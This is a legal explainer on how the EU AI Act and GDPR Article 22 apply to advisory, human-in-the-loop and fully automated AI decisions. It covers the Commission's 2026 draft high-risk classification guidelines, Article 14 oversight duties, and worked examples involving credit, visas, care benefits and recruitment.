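# Advisory, human-in-the-loop and fully automated AI decisions under the EU AI Act's duties for deployers

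## The three modes of AI decision-making and the laws that apply to them

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans a short list of practices, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, and leaves most other software with light duties or none. Some of these duties apply to the companies that make AI systems, and others to the organisations that use them, such as an employer that sorts job applications with software or a bank that scores loan applicants. Many of the same decisions are also covered by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since May 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes about a person without human involvement.

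Organisations differ in how much of a decision they hand over to AI. In *advisory mode*, the system gives information, a score or a recommendation, and a person makes the decision. In *human-in-the-loop mode*, the system proposes an outcome that takes effect only if a person approves it. In *fully automated mode with override*, the outcome takes effect automatically, but a person can stop, change or reverse it. These terms come from practice, and authors use them differently. The AI Act defines none of them, so an organisation has to work out its duties from what the system is for and how large a part a person actually played in the decision.

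### One loan application in three modes

Suppose a bank has bought a credit-scoring system from a software company. A woman applies to borrow €12,000 to replace her car. The system compares her application with the records of past borrowers and estimates an 11 per cent chance that she will default. The bank does not normally lend when that chance is above 8 per cent.

In advisory mode, the system's 11 per cent figure appears on a loan officer's screen next to the applicant's payslips and bank statements. The officer reads the file, may phone the applicant about a gap in her employment, and writes a decision with reasons. There is no decision, even in draft, until the officer writes one.

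In human-in-the-loop mode, the system also prepares a refusal letter. The letter waits in the officer's queue and goes out only if the officer presses "approve" rather than "reject".

In fully automated mode with override, the applicant receives her refusal seconds after she submits the form. The refusal stands unless an officer reverses it, either because a dashboard has flagged the case or because the applicant has complained.

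A rough way to tell the modes apart is to imagine that the officer does nothing all day. In advisory mode, applications remain undecided. In human-in-the-loop mode, finished refusals remain unsent. In automated mode, applicants still receive refusals.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their account of human involvement on much the same test. They call a required approval a "gate" and a power to override a "switch". On a scale of automation levels from 2000, the computer acts at level 5 if the human approves, and at level 6 unless the human vetoes within a set time. Baum and Laux argue that the step from level 5 to level 6, which the scale presents as one more increase in machine authority, changes the person's causal role in kind, because the computer needs the person's approval to act only at level 5. On their view, a bank runs an automated process if it holds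 each refusal for 24 hours and then sends it unless an officer objects, however closely the officer watches.

Their "human-in-the-loop" is wider than the term as defined above because it includes the advisory mode, where every decision also requires a human contribution. Separating the two modes is still useful because an officer who starts from a finished refusal does different work from one who starts from a blank page, and can finish it without forming a view of the applicant.

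Each decision has its own mode, so one system can run in two modes at once. For example, the bank could let the system grant loans on its own wherever the risk is under 4 per cent and send every proposed refusal to an officer. The mode also doesn't show how well the person does the job. If an officer approves three hundred refusals an hour, those decisions are still formally human-in-the-loop. Baum and Laux also note that a process can have a human in the loop and provide no real oversight.

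### How the AI Act classifies a system

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. The *provider* is whoever builds an AI system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then markets it or brings it into use under its own name. The *deployer* is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. In the loan example, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer, but a bank that builds a scoring system for its own use is both.

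The heavier duties depend on whether the system is high-risk, which depends on its *intended purpose*, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider makes the initial assessment, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the two routes into the high-risk class as follows.

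- Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, under one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, and if that product must also undergo an assessment by a third party. Many medical devices meet both conditions.
- Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list that runs from biometrics and education to employment, credit and the courts. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only a limited task and perform no profiling (the automated evaluation of personal aspects of an individual).

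The mode of use has little effect on either route. The Act's definition of an AI system covers software that generates "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", so a system that only recommends is within the Act's scope. The Annex III entry on credit covers systems intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The bank's system does that whether an officer reads the score, approves a refusal or never sees the case. It is therefore high-risk in all three modes, and the duties on human oversight (Article 14) and on deployers (Article 26) apply.

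Because so much depends on how the provider describes the system's intended purpose, providers have an incentive to describe it favourably. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission tries to prevent this for systems with many possible uses. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts the exclusion. The guidelines are not binding, even in final form, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

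A deployer can also become a provider. Under Article 25(1), this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. For example, if a bank's staff assess loan applicants with a general-purpose chatbot whose provider has clearly and consistently ruled out that use, the bank has given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act last summer, requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation in such cases, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The bank may therefore have to meet its new duties without help.

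Cases in which the deployer switches modes are harder. Suppose the provider sold the scoring system for use by loan officers, and the bank then connects it to the mailing system so that refusals go out automatically. The system was high-risk before and remains so. Whether the bank has made a substantial modification probably depends on what the provider foresaw when it assessed the system and on whether automatic refusal falls outside the purpose the provider described. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

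### Solely automated decisions under GDPR Article 22

The GDPR also applies to this loan. Its duties fall on the *controller*, the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data, which here is the bank. Article 22(1) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ...", meaning one made without human involvement, if the decision has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble to the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

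Article 22(2) allows such decisions in three cases:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the person has given explicit consent.

Where the controller relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to provide safeguards. These must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must supply the safeguards. Article 22(4) also limits the use of sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. A decision within the exceptions may be based on such data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest set out in law, and suitable safeguards are required in either case.

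Article 22 still applies to the automated loan refusal even though the officer can reverse it. The refusal took effect with no person involved, and the chance of a human review afterwards is one of the safeguards the bank owes the applicant because the decision was solely automated. So the bank still needs one of the three exceptions. Necessity for a contract is the most obvious one, but the EU's data protection authorities read it narrowly in guidelines they revised in February 2018. They expect a controller to consider whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same end.

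In human-in-the-loop mode, whether a decision counts as solely automated depends on what the human approval involves. Baum and Laux argue that the mere presence of a human in the chain satisfies the wording of Article 22, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone able to oversee the system effectively. They conclude that a well-run override can protect people better than a perfunctory approval. They may well be right about protection, but their argument understates Article 22, because token involvement is not enough under the same 2018 guidelines. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. On that reading, a rubber-stamped decision is still solely automated, and the bank again needs an exception.

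Article 22 of the GDPR can apply even to advisory mode. The Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives the score draws strongly on it.

The two laws can therefore give different results for the same system. The AI Act classifies a system in advance, based on the provider's description, and the classification holds for every case the system handles. Article 22 applies to each decision separately. If the loan officer reads each of twenty files on Monday but clicks through four hundred on Friday, the system's class under the AI Act stays the same, but Friday's refusals may well be solely automated decisions. The laws also differ in scope. As the European Commission points out, not every automated decision-making system is an AI system under the Act. A short script that refuses every applicant with an income under €20,000,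 using a rule written by a bank employee, would probably fall outside the AI Act, but Article 22 would apply to it.

Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR overrides the other. Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act (July 2026 wording), the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, apart from special provisions on bias correction and on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments).

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording it. One of the changes would let a solely automated decision count as necessary for a contract even where a human could have taken it. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) opposed this as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a first draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appears to have dropped the change. The Council agreed its negotiating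 position on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations between the institutions could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own position. Until the institutions agree on a text, Article 22 applies as it has since 2018.

### Two meanings of "legal", and four fields

Writers on this subject use "legal context" to mean either the administration of justice, which is the work of courts and judges, or any decision with legal effects, in whatever field. The AI Act's entry on courts concerns the administration of justice, while GDPR Article 22 concerns decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A dismissal has legal effects because it ends an employment contract, though no court is involved. A loan refusal arguably alters no existing right of the applicant, so lawyers usually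 place it under "similarly significant" effects. A tool that finds precedents for a judge is used in the administration of justice but makes no decision about anyone. The AI Act's entry on courts covers only systems for use by a judicial authority or on its behalf, or in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, so it excludes a law firm's own research tool.

Employment, credit, courts and healthcare enter the high-risk class at different points, and with different dates.

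| Field | Route | Main uses within the class | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Annex III, point 4 | Recruitment and selection; promotion, dismissal, task allocation, monitoring of staff | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit | Annex III, point 5(b) | Evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit score, except to detect fraud | 2 December 2027 |
| Courts | Annex III, point 8(a) | Helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law to the facts | 2 December 2027 |
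| Healthcare: medical devices | Article 6(1) and Annex I | AI that is a medical device, or a device's safety component, where the device needs third-party assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Healthcare: access and emergencies | Annex III, points 5(a) and 5(d) | Eligibility for public healthcare services; ranking of emergency calls; emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |

The wording of these entries affects which modes they cover. The courts entry describes a system that assists a judge, so the listed use is itself advisory. The employment entry refers in part to systems intended "to make decisions" on matters such as promotion and dismissal, and it is arguable whether that wording covers a system that only advises on them.

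Healthcare is the only one of the four fields that uses both routes, and both can apply to the same system. For example, an emergency triage tool may also be a medical device. In that case, the European Union's amending regulation requires the product law's assessment procedure but sets no separate date.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were originally due on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, and legislators postponed both dates in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on its own finding that standards were available. As the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and Council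 both rejected this and set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for product-related ones. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers.

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before a cut-off date only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. The cut-off used to be 2 August 2026, and the Commission's draft guidelines still give that date, but the amended text ties it to the new dates of application, as the old and new versions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* show. According to Recital 39 of the EU's amending regulation, the rule applies by type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off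 may keep selling others of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same.

Under this rule, a bank that installed its scoring system in 2025 and never significantly changes the design would have none of the Act's high-risk duties in 2028 or later. By the reasoning of recital 39, the same seems to be true of a bank that buys an unchanged copy in 2029. But a design may not stay unchanged for long, since providers of scoring models retrain and revise them. The preamble to the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, which includes a change of intended purpose.

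Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, such as courts and public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. That date was already in the original Act, although the law firm Cooley lists it as a new deadline for public-sector systems in general. It appears in an article on systems already on the market, so a court that starts using a newly designed system in 2028 should not rely on the 2030 date.

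Several duties already bind deployers in December 2026, whatever the mode:

- **The GDPR**, including Article 22.
- **The prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act.** Eight have applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists them, and those closest to decisions about individuals are social scoring, certain predictions of criminal offences, and emotion recognition at work and in education. A ninth, on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.
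- **AI literacy, under Article 4.** The original duty was to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. Since July 2026 providers and deployers must "take measures to support" its development, without having to guarantee any individual's level. Cooley describes this as a shift of the task towards the Commission and member states, but the first paragraph of the new article still addresses providers and deployers directly.
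- **Transparency, under Article 50.** Since 2 August 2026 providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, and deployers must disclose deepfakes.

Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on output from most kinds of Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant adverse effects. It is outside the postponed sections, so on the wording of Article 113 it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A loan applicant who asks her bank for an explanation today therefore has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

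## The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines: when advice counts as part of a decision

An Annex III system used in an advisory role is still subject to the high-risk duties unless the exemption in Article 6(3) applies. The European Commission explains how it interprets this exemption, which it calls the filter, in draft guidelines published on 19 May 2026.

The guidelines still seem to be a draft as of early December 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the main developments up to 24 November, and final classification guidelines are not among them. The consultation closed on 23 July, a month later than first planned. The Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*,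 a law firm's note from the consultation period, mentions no formal timeline, only a plan to finish before the high-risk rules take effect.

### Why a human sign-off does not change the class

Annex III is a list of purposes. In paragraph 70 of the draft, the European Commission reasons that adding a person to the process does not change a system's purpose or area of use, so human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The Act requires human oversight of a system because it is high-risk.

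One of the draft's examples is a system that works out whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit, how much they would receive and for how long, and then recommends an outcome to a case handler. The Commission classes this system as high-risk and lists it under the heading "Automated decisions determining eligibility", although its output is a recommendation to a person.

Paragraph 71 lets a provider cite the human role only as evidence that the system's own task is small. For example, if an official has already written a decision and a tool then corrects the grammar, the official's finished work shows how little remained for the tool to do. An approval step at the end does not reduce what the system has already done. The Commission therefore says that a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement.

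### The four conditions of Article 6(3)

A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions, and there is no separate test of how risky it is. But the Commission reads all four narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. They apply only to Annex III systems, so a medical device that is high-risk under Article 6(1) does not qualify.

Condition (a) covers a *narrow procedural task*, such as reformatting data or finding duplicates. In the draft's example, a system sorts school applications by the grade applied for, using what the form states and without assessing whether the child is suitable. Sorting is no longer procedural when the categories involve a judgement. A system that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" to an official, or that scores or ranks them, will normally fail the condition.

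Condition (b) covers systems that *improve the result of a previously completed human activity*. For example, once an official has decided an asylum claim, a tool may harmonise the terminology of the written decision, as long as it adds no reasoning and does not change the outcome. The Commission notes that legislators chose "improve" rather than "review", so a tool that checks a finished decision and offers a substantially different one does not qualify. The improvement also must not change the legal or economic position of the person concerned.

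Condition (c) covers systems that *detect decision-making patterns* or departures from them. The draft describes a tool that goes through eligibility checks officials have already completed and reports where a decision diverged from earlier ones in similar cases. This condition lets a system come closer to the substance of a decision than the other three do, since its report may lead an official to change a finished assessment, but the Commission limits the system to comparison. It must not derive criteria from old decisions and use them to propose a new assessment. Before an assessment is changed, a person must also properly review the case, looking again at the elements of the original assessment as well as at the system's report.

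Condition (d) concerns a *preparatory task*, which comes before the assessment, such as indexing or searching. The draft guidelines give the example of a tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions, information on jurisdiction and any internal guidelines. The tool supplies general material and does not analyse the case. The deciding factors for the Commission are the task's role in the process and how close it is to the final human decision.

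### Material influence

All four conditions rest on the idea that exempt systems do not *materially influence* a decision. Under Recital 53 of the Act, this means that they do not affect the substance of decision-making, and thereby its outcome. The Commission uses this idea to interpret the conditions rather than as a fifth condition, though in its worked examples it often cites material influence as the reason for refusing the exemption.

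Paragraph 108 applies this to advice. Output that informs an official's assessment can be preparatory only if it is a general input, such as background information. If the system's purpose is to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, the Commission holds that it plays a decisive role. The reason is that the system must apply the criteria to the facts before it can recommend anything, and doing so is the assessment itself, even if the official then repeats it.

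In discussing lie-detection tools at borders, the Commission also writes that a system's output may significantly influence a human's final decision because of overreliance and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

The draft's examples on benefits include an exempt chatbot that answers case handlers' factual questions, such as how old the applicant is, and a high-risk one that answers their legal questions about the claim being handled. So an officer could ask an exempt tool for the rules on residence. But if she asks whether this applicant's year in Canada breaks the residence requirement, and the tool's purpose is to answer such questions, the Commission treats the answer as a material influence on the decision, even though she remains responsible for it.

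### Why profiling always defeats the exemption

If an Annex III system profiles people, it is high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which the Commission divides into three elements: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and its objective is to evaluate personal aspects of an individual. An AI system always meets the first element, so the provider has to ask whether the system uses personal data and whether it evaluates someone, for instance by predicting their health, reliability or behaviour.

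The rule applies regardless of how much the profile influences the decision or whether the person profiled is the one the decision concerns. In one example, a tool looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions, which could satisfy condition (c). The Commission denies the tool the exemption because it also profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics.

Grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions about them from it. A customs system that assesses a shipment's risk from its route and container number is not profiling either, because it evaluates goods rather than a person. But *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Osborne Clarke, observes that systems for recruitment, credit assessment, migration and law enforcement usually profile people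 in some way. In those fields, the exemption will mostly be useful for clerical tools.

### Linked modules count as one system

Under paragraphs 75 and 90 of the draft, a provider cannot make a system exempt by keeping each of its parts small. If several AI systems form part of a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, the Commission treats the combination as a single system. The same applies to AI agents that work through linked actions.

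The clearest example comes from border control. One module calculates how often past travellers overstayed, by route and season, and produces only statistics. A second module, which follows fixed rules and is not an AI system, applies those rates to named travellers and flags some for further checks. Neither module is high-risk alone, but the Commission classifies the combination as high-risk because it assesses the risk that an individual poses.

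A procedural or preparatory function remains exempt if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that materially influence the case. A stand-alone translation tool can therefore be exempt, but not the same translation function inside an assistant that also steers the eligibility analysis. If a deployer buys exempt tools from two vendors and connects them, the vendors' separate assessments do not cover the combination.

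### Six outputs from one visa file

Suppose a man applies for a visa to visit his sister in Lyon for six weeks. His file contains a form, bank statements, a letter from his employer and the record of an interview. The consulate also has his application from two years ago. An AI system could give the visa officer six kinds of help with this file. The table applies the European Commission's examples and reasoning to each, assuming that each tool stands alone.

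| Output | What the officer receives | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | The employer's letter in French | Yes | It carries the content over without assessing it |
| Indexing | Documents in fixed folders, such as "identity documents" | Yes | It adds structure, provided it does not rank or hide anything |
| Summary | A neutral account of the interview | Yes, within limits | It must not judge credibility, suggest next steps or link his statements to the legal rules |
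| Flag | A mark on something in the file | Depends on the flag | A missing field is a formal matter; a doubt about his honesty is an evaluation |
| Score | A 30 per cent risk that he will overstay | No | It predicts his behaviour, which is profiling |
| Recommendation | "Refuse" | No | It contains an assessment of his case |

The exemption covers only some of the flags. If the man named a bakery as his employer in the earlier application and names a hotel now, a tool that highlights the two words side by side is exempt, because the Commission accepts marking verbatim differences as a narrow procedural task. The exemption no longer applies if the tool labels the change a credibility concern or proposes a follow-up question about it.

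The same distinction applies to benefits files. A tool may flag an incomplete form, so that the authority can return it to the applicant, without being high-risk. A tool that flags signs of fraud in a claim for sickness benefit is high-risk, even though a case handler then investigates. The Commission reasons that the flag determines whether the claim faces scrutiny, delay or possible refusal. Flagging an incomplete form also delays a claim, so delay alone can't explain the difference. The fraud flag also involves a judgement about the claim.

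The table is not ordered by possible harm. A mistranslated letter could get the man's application rejected, while an officer might disregard a poor score. The Commission exempts translation in benefits applications because it is an unavoidable step that does not decide eligibility. The exemption depends on whether the output evaluates the case, and a serious error can occur either way.

### Can a summary steer a decision?

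The hardest example to reconcile with this line is a system that summarises medical reports for a case handler who grants or denies healthcare benefits. The Commission exempts it because the system only summarises the reports and the case handler must review the relevant information in them before deciding.

In a hypothetical case, an 81-year-old woman applies for long-term care, and her file holds forty pages from three clinicians. One writes that she climbs stairs without help. Another writes that she manages this on good days and has fallen twice since March. A summary that includes the first remark but omits the second contains no score, recommendation or false statement, yet it could lead to her being refused the benefit. It would then affect the substance of the decision, in the terms of recital 53. The exemption must therefore depend mainly on the case handler reading the reports themselves.

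That reading is open to doubt. If the case handler reads all forty pages, the summary saves little time. If she reads only the passages the summary points to, she may never learn of the falls. And since classification depends on the intended purpose, the provider can formally meet the requirement by writing it into the instructions. This comes close to exempting a system by adding a human to it, which paragraph 71 rules out.

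The Commission could reply that the case handler still makes the whole assessment here, whereas someone who receives a recommendation starts from a finished one. That difference is real, but choosing which sentences to keep is a judgement about relevance, and a system that makes this judgement about whole documents, by labelling them "useful" or "less useful", loses the exemption. Another example, a tool that summarises a conversation between a case handler and an applicant, is easier to defend because the case handler was present and can notice what is missing.

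The limits on visa and asylum summaries probably apply to medical ones too. If the summary of the woman's reports showed whether she appeared to meet each legal criterion for care, it would be evaluating her claim. If it added a prognosis that no clinician had written, it would be predicting her health, which is profiling.

### Is the narrow reading justified?

The main argument for a narrow exemption is that a broad one would be easy to abuse. If human approval were enough, a provider could take a benefits-scoring system out of the high-risk class by adding a sentence to the manual saying that a person must approve the result. The provider would then avoid the high-risk duties, including Article 14, which is meant to ensure that human oversight is effective and not just a nominal sign-off.

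The argument against the draft's approach is that the full set of duties applies to tools that can do little damage. Osborne Clarke warned during the consultation that the filter could be narrower than many providers anticipate. For example, a small town might use an AI tool that reads scanned pension letters and recommends a heating allowance for everyone whose pension is below the limit. Even if the tool never recommends a refusal, it is high-risk under the draft because it recommends an outcome in an individual case. The Commission counts systems that grant benefits as high-risk too, partly because an authority may later reclaim what it granted by mistake. The provider would need risk management, data governance, technical documentation and cybersecurity measures, as it would for a system that predicts fraud.

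Critics can also object that paragraph 108 treats recommendations as influencing decisions without requiring evidence that they do. Recital 53 refers to an impact on the outcome, and some recommendations have none because the official would have reached the same result anyway. But a provider must classify its system before it goes on the market, when nobody knows how officials will respond to it. The provider can apply a rule about kinds of output at that point. This seems a good enough reason to treat recommendations as a class, even if the rule is heavy-handed for the heating allowance. If the rule proves too strict in practice, the European Commission can change the conditions of Article 6(3) through a delegated act, which would be binding.

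### Legal weight and what exemption means for the deployer

The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that they will become a benchmark for market surveillance authorities, and Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* expects national authorities to follow them. Secure Privacy advises anyone who departs from them to keep a written record of their reasons.

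The provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt. It must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database before placing it on the market or putting it into service. A market surveillance authority can re-examine the classification under Article 80 and order corrective action. It can also penalise a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules.

When a system is exempt, the deployer's duties under Chapter III no longer apply, and neither do most of the provider's. The authority in the long-term care example would have no duty under Article 26 to assign trained people to oversee the summaries. The applicant could not use Article 86 to demand an explanation of the summaries' role in the decision. The GDPR would still apply to her data and to the decision.

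A deployer therefore has reason to check the provider's claim before buying the system. The European Commission encourages deployers to look up the exemption in the EU database, and Osborne Clarke expects customers to refuse systems whose classification they dispute. The deployer also has to stay within the use the provider described. If the authority tells its case handlers to stop opening the medical reports and decide from the summaries alone, it may have changed the tool's intended purpose. Under Article 25(1), that could make the authority the provider of a high-risk system.

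## A job-application ranking tool used in each of the three modes

In the spring of 2028, when the high-risk duties for Annex III systems apply, a furniture retailer advertises jobs for warehouse shift leaders. It receives 1,000 applications and has 40 interview places. It sorts the applications with a ranking tool that a software company first put on the market that year, so the exception for older systems does not apply.

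*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes how such tools usually work. The software extracts structured information from each CV and the job description, converts both into lists of numbers, and measures how similar they are. Some tools use a large language model to produce a score instead. Both methods produce a ranking. One of the retailer's applicants ran shifts in a hospital kitchen for six years, supervising twelve people and planning the deliveries. Her CV doesn't mention a warehouse, and the tool ranks her 640th.

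### The same ranking in three modes

In advisory mode, the recruiters read all 1,000 files, each with its score beside it, and choose 40 people. A recruiter therefore reads the kitchen supervisor's file, though the score may bias the recruiter against it.

In human-in-the-loop mode, the tool proposes its top 40 applicants. A recruiter can swap names, then click "approve" once to send 40 invitations and 960 rejections without having to open the rejected applications.

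In automated mode, the 800 lowest-ranked applicants, including the kitchen supervisor, receive rejections at six in the evening unless someone intervenes. The recruiters then read the other 200 files and pick 40, so the process is automated for 800 people and advisory for 200.

The table shows how much reading each arrangement involves. A reviewer can read a CV and a cover letter in five minutes, but has time to see only the score and the last job title in twenty seconds.

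| Mode | Files a recruiter opens | At five minutes a file | At twenty seconds a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | All 1,000 | 83 h 20 min | 5 h 33 min |
| Human-in-the-loop, shortlist only | 40 | 3 h 20 min | 13 min |
| Human-in-the-loop, every proposed outcome | All 1,000 | 83 h 20 min | 5 h 33 min |
| Automated, only the remaining applicants | 200 | 16 h 40 min | 1 h 7 min |
| Automated, only the pending rejections | 800 | 66 h 40 min | 4 h 27 min |

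In the advisory mode, one recruiter needs just over two working weeks to review the files at five minutes each. At twenty seconds each, the review takes less than a day, yet the mode is formally the same. The human-in-the-loop mode saves the most time if the recruiter opens only the 40 files on the shortlist. That check protects the retailer from interviewing unsuitable people, but it doesn't protect the other 960 applicants, whose files the recruiter never opens.

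The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a similar case, in which a tool scores 500 CVs overnight and a manager glances at the ten proposed names and invites them all. The firm asks whether the AI or the human made the decision. The manager arguably decided to invite the ten, but it is hard to find any human decision about the other 490. Under GDPR Article 22, an authority would probably regard the retailer's 960 rejections as solely automated if nobody had opened the files.

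### Why the tool is high-risk in every mode

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular systems that place targeted job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, or evaluate candidates. The retailer's tool filters applications and evaluates candidates in all three modes.

The European Commission's draft guidelines include an example that is almost the same product. It compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores, rankings such as "top 5 candidates" or labels such as "high fit". Recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations. The Commission still classes the tool as high-risk, because its rankings are a primary input for the decision and could, for example, rank candidates with disabilities lower. Under paragraph 254 of the draft, it is enough that an evaluation "appreciably influences"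 the decision, for instance by moving some applicants up the list, even if it does not determine who gets the job.

The Article 6(3) exemption is not available either, because the tool uses personal data to assess each applicant's suitability, which is profiling. The retailer can use exempt software for other parts of the process, such as scheduling interviews or checking a professional accreditation against an official register.

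Some of the draft's distinctions are slight. A tool that organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search is exempt, while a tool that searches CV databases against a recruiter's criteria and returns a shortlist is high-risk. But a recruiter who searches the exempt database for "shift leader, five years" also gets a shorter list. The difference seems to be that the database only returns what the recruiter searched for, while the other tool assesses which candidates match.

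According to Recital 57 of the Act, hiring is on the list because such systems can affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers, and may repeat old patterns of discrimination, for example against women, certain age groups or people with disabilities. The European Commission adds that recruitment is the main way into the labour market, and that employers know far more than applicants do about the job and the other candidates. The kitchen supervisor, for example, can't see the ranking or compare her file with the one ranked fortieth.

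Human recruiters discriminate too, so the recital's second reason needs some support. One difference is that a single tool applies the same pattern to all 1,000 files, and to the files of every other employer that bought it, whereas two recruiters may have different prejudices and one may correct the other.

In a July 2026 letter published by Statewatch (2026), a staff committee warned that a system that ranks and recommends candidates may in practice determine the outcome, even when a human formally makes the final decision. The committee asked for criteria that people can understand, explain and monitor.

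### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 places its duty on the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists five things that the system must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand and monitor the system (a).** The retailer's overseer should know that the tool compares wording, and that it can therefore underrate an unusual career.
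- **Remain aware of automation bias (b).** The overseer should know that people tend to follow a score without checking it.
- **Interpret the output correctly (c).** A score of 41 out of 100 may measure how closely a CV resembles the job description. It is not a 41 per cent chance of doing the job well.
- **Disregard, override or reverse the output (d).** The overseer must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system. A recruiter must be able to invite the applicant ranked 640th.
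- **Intervene or stop the system (e).** A "stop" button or similar procedure must bring it to a halt in a safe state. For the retailer, that would mean that unsent rejections stay unsent.

The five points matter to different degrees in each mode. Point (b) applies "in particular" to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, which describes the advisory and human-in-the-loop modes. Point (e), the ability to stop the system, matters most in automated mode, where letters go out without anyone watching. In advisory mode, a recruiter can achieve much the same effect by hiding the score column.

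Article 14(3) allows two kinds of oversight measure: those the provider builds into the system, where technically feasible, and those it identifies for the deployer to carry out. The software company could, for example, design the tool to hide the score until the recruiter has recorded a first impression, or to hold rejections for two days. It could leave the retailer to limit how many files a recruiter handles in a day. It has to identify measures of either kind before it sells the tool.

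*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this division of labour does not match what psychologists know about the bias. Its suspected causes include tiredness, workload, task difficulty, interface design, and whether people have to answer for the results. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, and the employer controls the workload, yet the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it plausible that employers must also make overseers aware of the bias, as far as the employers control its causes, because Article 26 requires employers to give overseers the necessary training and support.

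They also doubt that awareness is the right target. Halving the number of files a recruiter reviews each day may reduce automation bias without making the recruiter more aware of it. A recruiter with twenty seconds for each file can know all about the bias and still have little except the score on which to base a decision.

The opposite risk is that a provider anxious to comply designs a tool that encourages people to distrust it. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that overcorrection can also harm people. If the retailer's recruiters reject top-ranked candidates only because they distrust the ranking, some suitable people lose their interviews.

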